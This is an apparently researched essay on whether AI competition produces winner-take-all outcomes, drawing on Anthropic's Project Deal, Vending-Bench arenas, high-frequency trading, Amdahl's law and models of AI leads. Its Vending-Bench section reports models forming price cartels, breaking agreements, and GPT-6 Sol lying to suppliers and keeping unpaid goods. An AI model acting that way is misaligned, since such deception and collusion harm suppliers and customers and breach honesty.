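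Radio is close to Rosen's ideal case because a broadcast costs the same however many people listen. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, had four of them each run a station. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Petersson (2026) shows that Anthropic's Claude had about 60% of the listeners on 22 June. Google's Gemini had briefly held nearly 70% earlier that month. The audience was concentrated, as Rosen's theory predicts, but Gemini did not keep its lead. Petersson could not tell why listeners came to prefer Claude, which may have had better taste in music or replied to them more often.

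Companies that buy AI don't all choose the premium product, though in a superstar market most would pay extra for it. The blogger Willison (2026) cites estimates for July from Ramp, which has billing data from 70,000 businesses that use its payment cards. Of the spending on Anthropic's models, 28.0% went to Opus 4.8 and only 8.0% to the more expensive Fable 5. Willison thinks Fable's cost has made it less popular.

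Employers can also create disproportionate rewards on purpose. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen consider a vice-president whose salary triples on the day he becomes president, even though his skills have not. They argue that the large salary makes sense as a prize, because it gives everyone below a reason to work hard. Such a prize is useful when an employer can see who did better but can't easily measure by how much. The more luck affects the ranking, the larger the gap between prizes has to be to motivate the same effort.

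A large gap between prizes therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large return to ability. Suppose the winner gets $300 and the loser $100. With r = 1, a competitor with a 10% advantage earns $205 on average and its rival $195, a difference of 5%, although one of them always gets three times as much as the other. With r = 50, the averages are $298 and $102. The prizes are the same in both cases, so the return to ability can't be judged from them alone.

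AI services face a tournament when a government or company awards a whole contract to one supplier, or when developers compete for first place on a ranking that customers follow. Most customers can avoid creating one by paying for the amount they use, comparing the results themselves, and sending different tasks to different suppliers.

### Winning the market without keeping the value

An AI developer can also compete by doing the same work more cheaply. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, found that OpenAI's model matched Fable 5 on a set of coding tests at less than half the cost per task. A developer with this kind of advantage can win every customer and still earn little.

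Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of a product and will pay up to 15 for it. One firm spends 9 to supply each unit and its rival spends 10, and customers always buy from whichever firm charges less. The rival can't charge less than 10 without making a loss, so the lower-cost firm charges just under 10 and makes all 100 sales. But its profit is only about 1 per unit, or 100 in total, while the customers together pay about 500 less than they were willing to.

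| Leader's unit cost | Rival | Leader's best price | Leader's sales | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Cost 10, can supply everyone | Just under 10 | 100 | About 10 |
| 9 | Cost 10, can supply everyone | Just under 10 | 100 | About 100 |
| 8 | Cost 10, can supply everyone | Just under 10 | 100 | About 200 |
| 9 | None | 15 | 100 | 600 |

Sales are winner-take-all in every row, but as long as there is a rival, profit is proportional to the leader's cost advantage. Profit jumps from 100 to 600 when the rival disappears, even though the leader has not improved. A leader could cause this by taking all the sales for a year, if the rival then gave up and nobody replaced it.

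Limits on supply help the leader too. If the rival can supply only 50 customers, the leader can charge the other 50 the full 15 and make 300, three times as much as it would by undercutting. The rival can then raise its price well above 10. A shortage of chips could therefore let several AI developers make good profits at once, even if customers cared only about price.

Over time, imitation reduces what a leader can keep. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products. Innovators captured roughly 7% at first, but those profits then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up, a rate that leaves about a tenth of the original profit after ten years.

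Nordhaus's figure is an average for American businesses outside farming, which he inferred from overall profits and productivity, not from individual inventions. It doesn't show how innovators divided the 2.2% among themselves, so one company in each field could have taken nearly all of it. If AI created $10 trillion of value, 2.2% would still be $220 billion. The estimate is also about firms that sell what they invent. A developer that kept its best AI to itself, to trade on markets or design weapons, would not pass most of the value on to customers.

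### Anthropic's marketplace

In December 2025 Anthropic tested how much a better AI helps in bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without consulting the employees.

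Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants knew that only one version would lead to real exchanges, but not which one or how the versions differed. The real version used only Opus agents and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

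In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about 2.07 more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic calculated this by comparing each person's results in the two markets, so the difference doesn't reflect who had the most desirable belongings. The four markets had 782 deals in total, an average of 5.7 per person in each market, counting both purchases and sales. If the mixed markets were typical, someone with Opus made about 6.7 deals and someone with Haiku about 4.6.

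Opus also got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so each effect was a little over a fifth of the median and about an eighth of the mean. In one market, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another, a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. A person making the average 2.8 purchases and 2.8 sales would gain about $15 from the better prices.

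These figures are less certain than the number of deals. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not assign who traded with whom. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the price estimates would partly measure that rather than skill at haggling. An item was 7 percentage points more likely to sell if an Opus agent offered it, but chance could plausibly explain this difference.

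The results were nowhere near winner-take-all. People with Haiku still sold things and bought things they wanted, and their agents could refuse any deal, which limited how much they could lose on one. It is harder to tell whether the returns were proportional to ability, because nobody knows how much better Opus is than Haiku at bargaining. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Opus 4.5 as for Haiku. Compared with that difference, 45% more deals and prices 12–13% better than the average are much less than proportional, but a model's price is only a rough guide to its ability.

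The market also lacked most of what would let an advantage grow. It lasted a week, everyone started with the same budget, and no one could use their profits to get a better agent. The traders were colleagues, some of whom had asked their agents to be nice. A company that negotiates thousands of supply contracts a year could gain far more from the same percentage advantage, especially if its profit margin is thin.

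Telling an agent to bargain harder made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. So a person with a weaker agent couldn't make up for the disadvantage just by telling it to bargain harder.

People with the weaker agent also seemed not to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split like that could easily arise by chance, but the group was too small to rule out a real preference.

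Customers who can't tell that their agent is worse have no reason to replace it, so people with better agents could keep their advantage for years. But a company can't win the whole market by making its agent 10% better if customers don't notice the difference. Unnoticed differences in quality could therefore make AI users less equal while keeping the AI market more evenly divided than Rosen's theory predicts.

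### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is a longer test of competition between AI systems. In *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and keep the machine stocked, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Vending-Bench Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

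The Arena comes close to the price competition described above. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers there almost always choose the cheapest option. Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors', refused to lower the price when sales stopped, and wrote about "premium positioning". It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Models also gain cost advantages by negotiating. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

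Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances over four Arena games in September. Those for a July round are approximate and come from the Japanese site TechFeed.

| Round | Model | Balance when alone | Balance in the Arena | Share of the Arena total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 40% |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 30% |
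| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 30% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $7,400 | 42% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $7,000 | 40% |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | $3,200 | 18% |

In September the leader, GPT-6 Sol, got 40% of the money, when an equal split would have given it 33%. We might expect one model to take almost everything if customers buy from the cheapest machine. Competition also narrowed GPT-6 Sol's earnings lead over Opus 5.5, from 56% when each ran alone to 30% in the Arena. This is probably because a competitor can match a price cut within a day or sell different products. A machine also holds limited stock, so the cheapest one can't serve everyone.

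Luck could account for some of the ranking. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September, but if three equally good models played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. Stronger evidence that it was the best of the three is that it also earned far more than the others over six games it played alone. The $164 gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too small to show that either is better. In July, the model that had done better alone came second in the Arena, but its scores had varied so much that GPT-5.6 Sol may have been just as good.

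Collusion doesn't explain who won. In the five Arena games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It finished behind GPT-5.5, which never agreed to do so, and Opus 4.8, which did. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and came second. In September, no model colluded, and there was still a clear winner.

The economics of price-fixing would lead us to expect this. A cartel raises prices for all its members, so it can increase their profits without changing their ranking. It also rewards whoever cheats. In July GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a certain drink for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Since customers choose the cheapest machine, one cent could be enough to take most of the sales. Over the whole round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, so breaking more agreements was not enough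 to win.

Other misconduct may have mattered more. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers about competing offers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Real suppliers might have sued or stopped delivering. But honesty didn't always hurt a model's results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won in July despite paying customers $655 in refunds over the six games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54.

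Earning money in this setting takes a different ability from the one that general tests measure. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its index of general intelligence and GPT-6 Astra a score of 61. When each ran a vending machine alone, Fable 5.1 ended the year with $5,422 and Astra with $15,515. Petersson suggests that changes in training may be one reason for such reversals. When Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, he recalled that Anthropic had described removing some training meant to develop business skills.

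The highest-scoring model may also not be the best value for money. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as Astra, but a year of running it cost $104 in computing fees, compared with $810 for Astra. If the simulated dollars were real, Astra's owner would end up with less than 3% more than Sol's after paying these fees. All these scores are far below what may be possible. The research group Epoch AI quotes an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. A model that found such a strategy might lead by much more than any has so far, though its rivals in the Arena could copy its prices.

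Real businesses have been harder for AI than simulated ones. Between early March and 22 June 2026, a shop in San Francisco that Claude ran for Andon Labs took $17,194 in revenue and used $15,744 worth of computing, not counting rent, wages or stock. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most real profit. All 15 of the businesses it lists were losing money, and together they had made 12 sales. A prize for the highest profit would have gone to a business that had spent only $18 and sold nothing, because it had the smallest loss.

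## When speed decides the outcome

In a race, an advantage in speed can be worth everything or very little, depending on how much finishing times vary. Suppose two companies are trying to make the same discovery and the first to succeed gets the whole prize. Each is as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other, however long it has already been trying. Statisticians call finishing times of this kind exponential. If the companies' speeds are a and b, the first one wins with probability

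a / (a + b)

A company that is twice as fast as its rival therefore wins 67% of the time, so its average winnings are twice its rival's. This is Tullock's formula with r = 1, where the returns are exactly proportional to speed.

Most projects have several stages that a company has to complete in order. Suppose there are ten, each as unpredictable as the single stage above. The next company to complete a stage has a two-thirds chance of being the faster one, whatever has happened so far. The race is like a match of up to 19 games in which the first to win ten games wins the match. The faster company wins about 94% of these races, or 14 times as many as its rival, although it is only twice as fast. If finishing times don't vary, it wins every race.

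| Speed advantage | Wins with 1 stage | 10 stages | 100 stages | 1,000 stages | Finishing times certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 58% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 times | 67% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 91% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |

Speed produces a winner-take-all result when only the first to finish gets a reward and the gap between the average finishing times is much larger than the variation due to luck. The gap grows in proportion to the number of stages in the race, but the variation grows only with the square root of that number. A 10% speed advantage therefore matters little in a short race but nearly decides a race with a thousand stages. This assumes that luck in one stage is independent of luck in the next. A company that began with a wrong theory might be slow at every stage, and its bad luck would not average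 out over a long race.

Dividing the prize also changes the result. If the companies run 1,000 one-stage races for 1,000 small prizes, the one that is twice as fast wins about 667 and its rival about 333. Having more competitors also reduces the faster company's share, and against nine rivals at half its speed it wins a one-stage race only 18% of the time. A slower company can also win by starting earlier. If finishing times are certain and the slower company needs 12 months, a company that is 10% faster needs 10.9, so the slower one wins with a five-week head start.

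### Races on stock exchanges

The best-measured races are between high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) traces these races to the way exchanges work. When a trader has posted an offer to sell a share and news makes the share worth more, the offered price is too low. The trader hurries to withdraw the offer, and other firms hurry to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive gets the profit. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has equally fast computers, one of them has to be first.

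Firms have paid a great deal for tiny gains in speed. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. One use of the cable was to be first to exploit price gaps between a contract on the S&P 500 share index, which trades in Chicago, and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of these gaps fell from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, so traders had to be faster to catch one, but the profit from doing so stayed about the same. Cramton and colleagues valued trading on these gaps at about $75 million a year.

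Ordinary trading records leave out failed orders, so researchers could not see who had lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used every message to and from the London Stock Exchange concerning 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly later, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead.

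The winner of each race takes the profit, but no firm was far enough ahead of its closest rivals to win nearly all the races. Speed separated a handful of firms from the rest of the market. The top three won about 55% of the races and the top six won 82%. The same six also accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were mostly racing one another.

The total gains are also small compared with the market. Races made up about a fifth of trading in FTSE 100 shares, but the average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money, judging by the price one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about £60 million a year for British shares, or roughly £4 for every £100,000 traded, and about $5 billion a year for stock exchanges worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. A faster trader can't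 increase what a race is worth, because that is only the gap between the old price and the new one, multiplied by the number of shares on offer at the old price.

A trading firm's profit depends more on being faster than its rivals than on its absolute speed. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) studied 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares between 2010 and 2014. They estimate that the fastest firm took in about 51,000 kronor a day, the next four about 26,300 each, and the rest about 10,900 each, after allowing for some differences in trading style. Once they accounted for a firm's speed rank, its actual reaction time made no detectable difference. The fastest firms reached more of the trading opportunities but didn't earn more per krona traded.

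Whether these returns are disproportionate depends on the measure. The fastest firm reacted in 10 to 62 millionths of a second, while the average for all the firms was about 25 thousandths of a second, at least 400 times as long. Earning five times as much as the slower firms is modest compared with that difference in speed. But a firm close behind the leader might need only a tiny improvement to overtake it, and moving into first place was associated with almost twice the revenue.

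The fastest firms might also have been the most skilful. To separate speed from skill, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections. Firms that rose in the speed ranking improved their revenue more than firms that fell. Only seven such changes in rank occurred, so this only suggests that speed itself was responsible.

Cramton and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions to remove the prize for being first. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A firm five millionths of a second faster than its rival would benefit only if its order made an auction that the rival's just missed, which would happen about one time in 20,000. Otherwise, the two firms would have to compete by offering a better price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would lower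 the cost of immediate trades by 17%. An AI that understood a news report a second before anyone else would still profit, because it could trade in several auctions before its rivals reacted.

### AI shoppers that take the first offer

The exchange's rules reward speed in share trading, and the habits of AI agents could reward it in a market where they shop for people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study such agents. In it, customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay.

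The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that supplied everything, and an incomplete order was worth nothing. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models.

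GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the market showed them only the three best-matching businesses. But every model that Bansal and colleagues tested for the effect of arrival order strongly favoured the first offer. Agents chose first offers between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose third offers, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some settings. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, when GPT-4.1 was choosing a contractor and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5.

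Bansal and colleagues call this an advantage of speed over quality, but they don't report a test in which the later offers were better by a known amount. Their figures therefore show how readily the agents accept an early offer, but not how much better a later one would have to be for the agents to choose it. If an agent pays before the second offer arrives, improving that offer can't change the agent's choice.

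This habit may also explain why more choice made customers worse off. When the market returned 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to restaurant customers fell 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to reason very little, and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more businesses that don't suit the customer, some of which reply early and win the order.

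Newer models can compare options well when shown them together. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small open models chose the hotel listed first 88–100% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead chose largely by price and quality.

Order still matters when little else separates the options. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small versions of GPT-5.4 strongly favoured the first of two software tools with identical descriptions, while Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shopping agents were strongly biased towards the first option. But these experiments varied the order of a list, not the time at which offers arrived, so we don't know whether the newest models would wait for a second offer.

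A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and then show them to the customer's agent together, much as a batch auction does with orders for shares. A business that replied in one second would then have no speed advantage over one that replied in 50, and a capable agent could choose the better offer.

Sellers can also gain by adjusting prices sooner. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), an AI pricing agent competed with four standard learning algorithms in separate simulations. It took 71–72% of total profit over 2,000 rounds by adapting faster and undercutting them. A second AI agent also outperformed one of these algorithms, but the advantage disappeared against learning algorithms that had full information. Adapting quickly may bring little profit against better-informed rivals.

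However, a seller that wins customers by cutting its price may not make much from them. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had eleven models sell to the same simulated customers against the same three bots. Profits ranged from $266 to $2,976 and depended more on profit per sale than on how often a model won. The best models also adapted faster when customers' preferences changed.

### Steps that thinking can't shorten

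Most work outside a computer includes steps that take the same time however fast anyone thinks. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole job. If a share p of the original time speeds up s times and the rest stays the same, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 days, and the work that fills 90 of them becomes 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes ten, so the whole job takes 10.9 days. That is about 9.2 times as fast as before, close to the tenfold limit that Thorstad pointed out.

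| Share of the work that speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times overall | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

In a laboratory, experiments can take the same time however fast an AI thinks, so luck can largely decide which AI finishes first. On a project that would take people nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, an AI that thinks 200 times as fast as people finishes about 16 days before one that thinks 100 times as fast. If each AI's experiments typically run about a month early or late, the faster AI wins only about 65% of the time.

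Fixed steps can also magnify a small lead if competitors have to queue for them. Suppose two AIs are designing computer chips, and the only suitable factory makes one design at a time and takes three months to make each. The AI that finishes its design an hour before the other gets its chips three months earlier. With a second factory, it would get them only an hour earlier. The owner of the only factory could also decide to serve the slower AI first, in which case access to the factory would matter more than speed.

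### Speed on the battlefield

In war, AI could greatly speed up decisions but not the movement of forces and supplies. If planning an attack takes two hours and moving forces into place takes four, instant planning would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that limits like these would make having the first general AI less of an advantage than many people expect.

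Weisiger accepts that such an AI could fight in ways people can't, for example by directing swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences. But opponents respond to every innovation. In Ukraine, both sides have used jamming and simple nets against drones. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply would limit even an army with superhuman commanders. Weisiger adds that less advanced AI could give armies many of the benefits of speed, which would narrow the gap between the first country with general AI and a well-equipped rival.

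Nuclear weapons set a further limit. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would try to disarm a nuclear power by force as long as the weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political success. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the governments it wanted.

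These are good reasons to doubt that faster decisions alone would let one country dominate the others. They would be weaker if the fighting ended before the slower side could design and produce a defence against a new weapon, or if AI greatly increased factory output or made hidden missiles easy to find. Weisiger himself expects the gap to widen between armies that use AI effectively and those that don't.

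Speed matters most when a decision has a deadline. If a defender has ten seconds to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, a system that decides in nine seconds may save the target, while one that takes eleven can't. Deciding in one second adds little, unless the system can use the extra time to aim better or fire again.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Purely digital work has fewer steps that can't speed up. An AI can write a program, run it and correct it without waiting for a delivery or for cells to grow, so an AI twice as fast may finish in close to half the time. Weisiger considers cyberattacks the most plausible area for AI to outperform people by a wide margin, but he points out that an AI would have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to outside networks.

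Attackers and defenders often search the same program for the same flaws. Attackers can exploit a flaw if they find it before defenders fix it, and they may need only one. But defenders can search a new program before they release it, and with a long enough head start they could beat a faster attacker.

Defenders also have to get the fix to users, which can take much longer than writing it. Suppose the slowest users take 30 days to install a fix, while attackers need 20 days to work out the flaw from the published fix and build an attack. Those users are exposed for ten days. If AI makes both sides' digital work 100 times as fast but installation still takes 30 days, attackers are ready in about five hours and the slowest users are exposed for almost the whole month. The same speedup helps attackers far more. If computers installed the fix automatically within two hours, they would be protected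 before the attack was ready.

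## Whether the leader in AI pulls away or is caught

An AI developer can exploit a better system only until its rivals have one as good. How long that takes depends partly on how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. In a simple model, each developer's capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^k

Suppose a leader starts at 2 and a follower at 1, and neither learns anything from the other.

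| k | Time passed | Leader reaches | Follower reaches | Leader's advantage | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 130 | 121 | 1.08 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 5 | 297 | 148 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 87 | 6.25 | 14 to 1 | 0.59 |

When k is 0.5, capability after time t is (√A0 + t/2)^2, where A0 is the starting level, so a head start matters less as t grows. The lead holds when k is 1 and grows when k is above 1. Naam's and Felten's models of slow improvement both behave like the case where k is 0.5.

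The last column shows how long after the leader the follower reaches any given level. This delay stays the same throughout each row, because both developers follow the same path and the follower started further back, but the amount the leader gains during the delay changes. So if all we know is that a follower has stayed three months behind, we can't tell whether the leader's advantage in capability is shrinking, holding steady or growing.

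Real rivals learn from each other. Suppose k is 1 and the follower closes half the remaining gap, on a logarithmic scale, each year by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or stealing its files. A 2-to-1 advantage falls to 1.41 to 1 after one year, 1.19 after two and 1.02 after five. If k is above 1, the outcome depends on whether copying closes the gap faster than feedback widens it. A follower that only copies can catch up with the leader but can't overtake it.

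### Feedback that widens a lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI becomes permanent economic dominance. A country or bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself and, without a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this concerns income and growth, and its holder might never try to dominate anyone.

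Sytsma's model follows the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale, then

dx/dt = b·z − c·x

dz/dt = a·x − d·z

Here b measures how much a bloc's AI improves through wider use, for example by getting data from users, and a measures how much better AI increases use. The rates c and d measure how quickly each gap would close by itself as knowledge spreads. The lead grows if a·b exceeds c·d. Suppose c and d are both 0.2, so c·d is 0.04. If a and b are both 0.1, a·b is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, a·b is 0.09 and the gap eventually grows by about 10% a year. A lead can therefore widen even if every discovery leaks and no AI improves itself.

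A shortage of chips slows the leader down in this model, but it can also protect the lead. If the leader uses its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can, the follower never has enough chips to catch up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges and initial advantages that lasted between three months and two years. In about 21% of them the blocs converged. In 51% the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included AI progress that fed directly on itself. In the other 28% the gap was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

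We shouldn't read these percentages as probabilities, because most of the divergence follows from the range Sytsma chose for the rate at which a lead in quality reinforces itself. Sytsma drew that rate uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and in this model a positive rate is enough to make the gap grow.

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from the nearest thing to an estimate of the effect of automating AI research. Software improvements have recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. Eth and Davidson, whom Sytsma cites, think automating the research could speed this up three- to sixfold. Sytsma takes a speedup of four, then assumes that half of software progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. The lead then grows by about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale. But the model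 applies 0.5 as a compound growth rate to the existing lead. The calculation and the model agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. Beyond that point, the model's leads grow faster than the calculation supports.

A speedup of that size would still matter a lot if only one developer had it. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its rival, and its software then doubles in effectiveness every six weeks instead of every six months. By the time the rival automates too, the leader's software advantage has grown by a factor of eight.

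Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The six-month rise is more striking than the level, because at 90% the same calculation would give a tenfold speedup.

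Such a speedup would keep growing only if k is above 1 for AI research, which nobody has established. To pull away, the leader also needs to keep its automated researchers to itself. If every developer has similar ones, the others speed up too.

Commercial success can help a developer build more capable models as well. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training them directly on feedback from users. A developer whose model anyone can download may never see how people use it. Revenue also pays for the next round of investment.

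### Diminishing returns and imitation

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer can keep outspending everyone else and still lose nearly all of its advantage. They compare a frontier developer, whose training budget grows 3.57-fold every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Better hardware and algorithms make each dollar go 3.9 times as far every year for both of them. Gundlach and colleagues judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and assume that loss falls with effective computing power C as

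L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

However much computing power a developer buys, its loss stays above 1.7, so both developers approach the same floor. If both start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 operations, the equations give these results:

| Years passed | Frontier budget | Frontier's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

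The advantage peaks after a little over three years. By the tenth year it has more than halved, even though the frontier developer is spending 336,000 times as much as its rival.

However, the leader is caught only when the gap is measured by loss. Measured by effective computing power, its advantage grows 3.57-fold a year without limit. Loss may be the better measure for a task like summarising an email, where slightly better prediction of the next word hardly changes the result, but computing power may be the better measure in a contest. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, a player's odds of winning rose with the ratio of its computing power to its opponent's, until the players approached perfect play. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not hold in contests. They also find that the frontier developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several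 correct answers in a row.

The result also depends on shared knowledge. If the meek developer had access to better hardware but none of the new algorithms, the gap in loss after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. Diminishing returns would still close the gap eventually, but far more slowly.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) had come much closer to the best model at any price. But when they grouped open models by size, as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call these data inconclusive. A gap on any test also has to close once the leader nears full marks, even if the follower isn't catching up at anything else.

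Gundlach and colleagues model AI that learns to imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their model applies to AI that learns by trial and error or from AI-generated data. Developers now rely heavily on both methods, so the floor of 1.7 may no longer limit what a leader can gain.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a follower could catch up even without diminishing returns. (The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the best people at every kind of thinking.) A follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. A state can steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, most experts put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five protects against a determined attack by a powerful state.

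Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any single advance would be decisive. An AI at level 30 might overpower rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, the leader has to get many steps ahead, and each step gives its rivals something new to copy. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI could also help companies protect their secrets. A stolen model is also less useful to a thief without enough chips to run it, and it soon goes out of date if the leader is improving fast.

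### How far behind the followers are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

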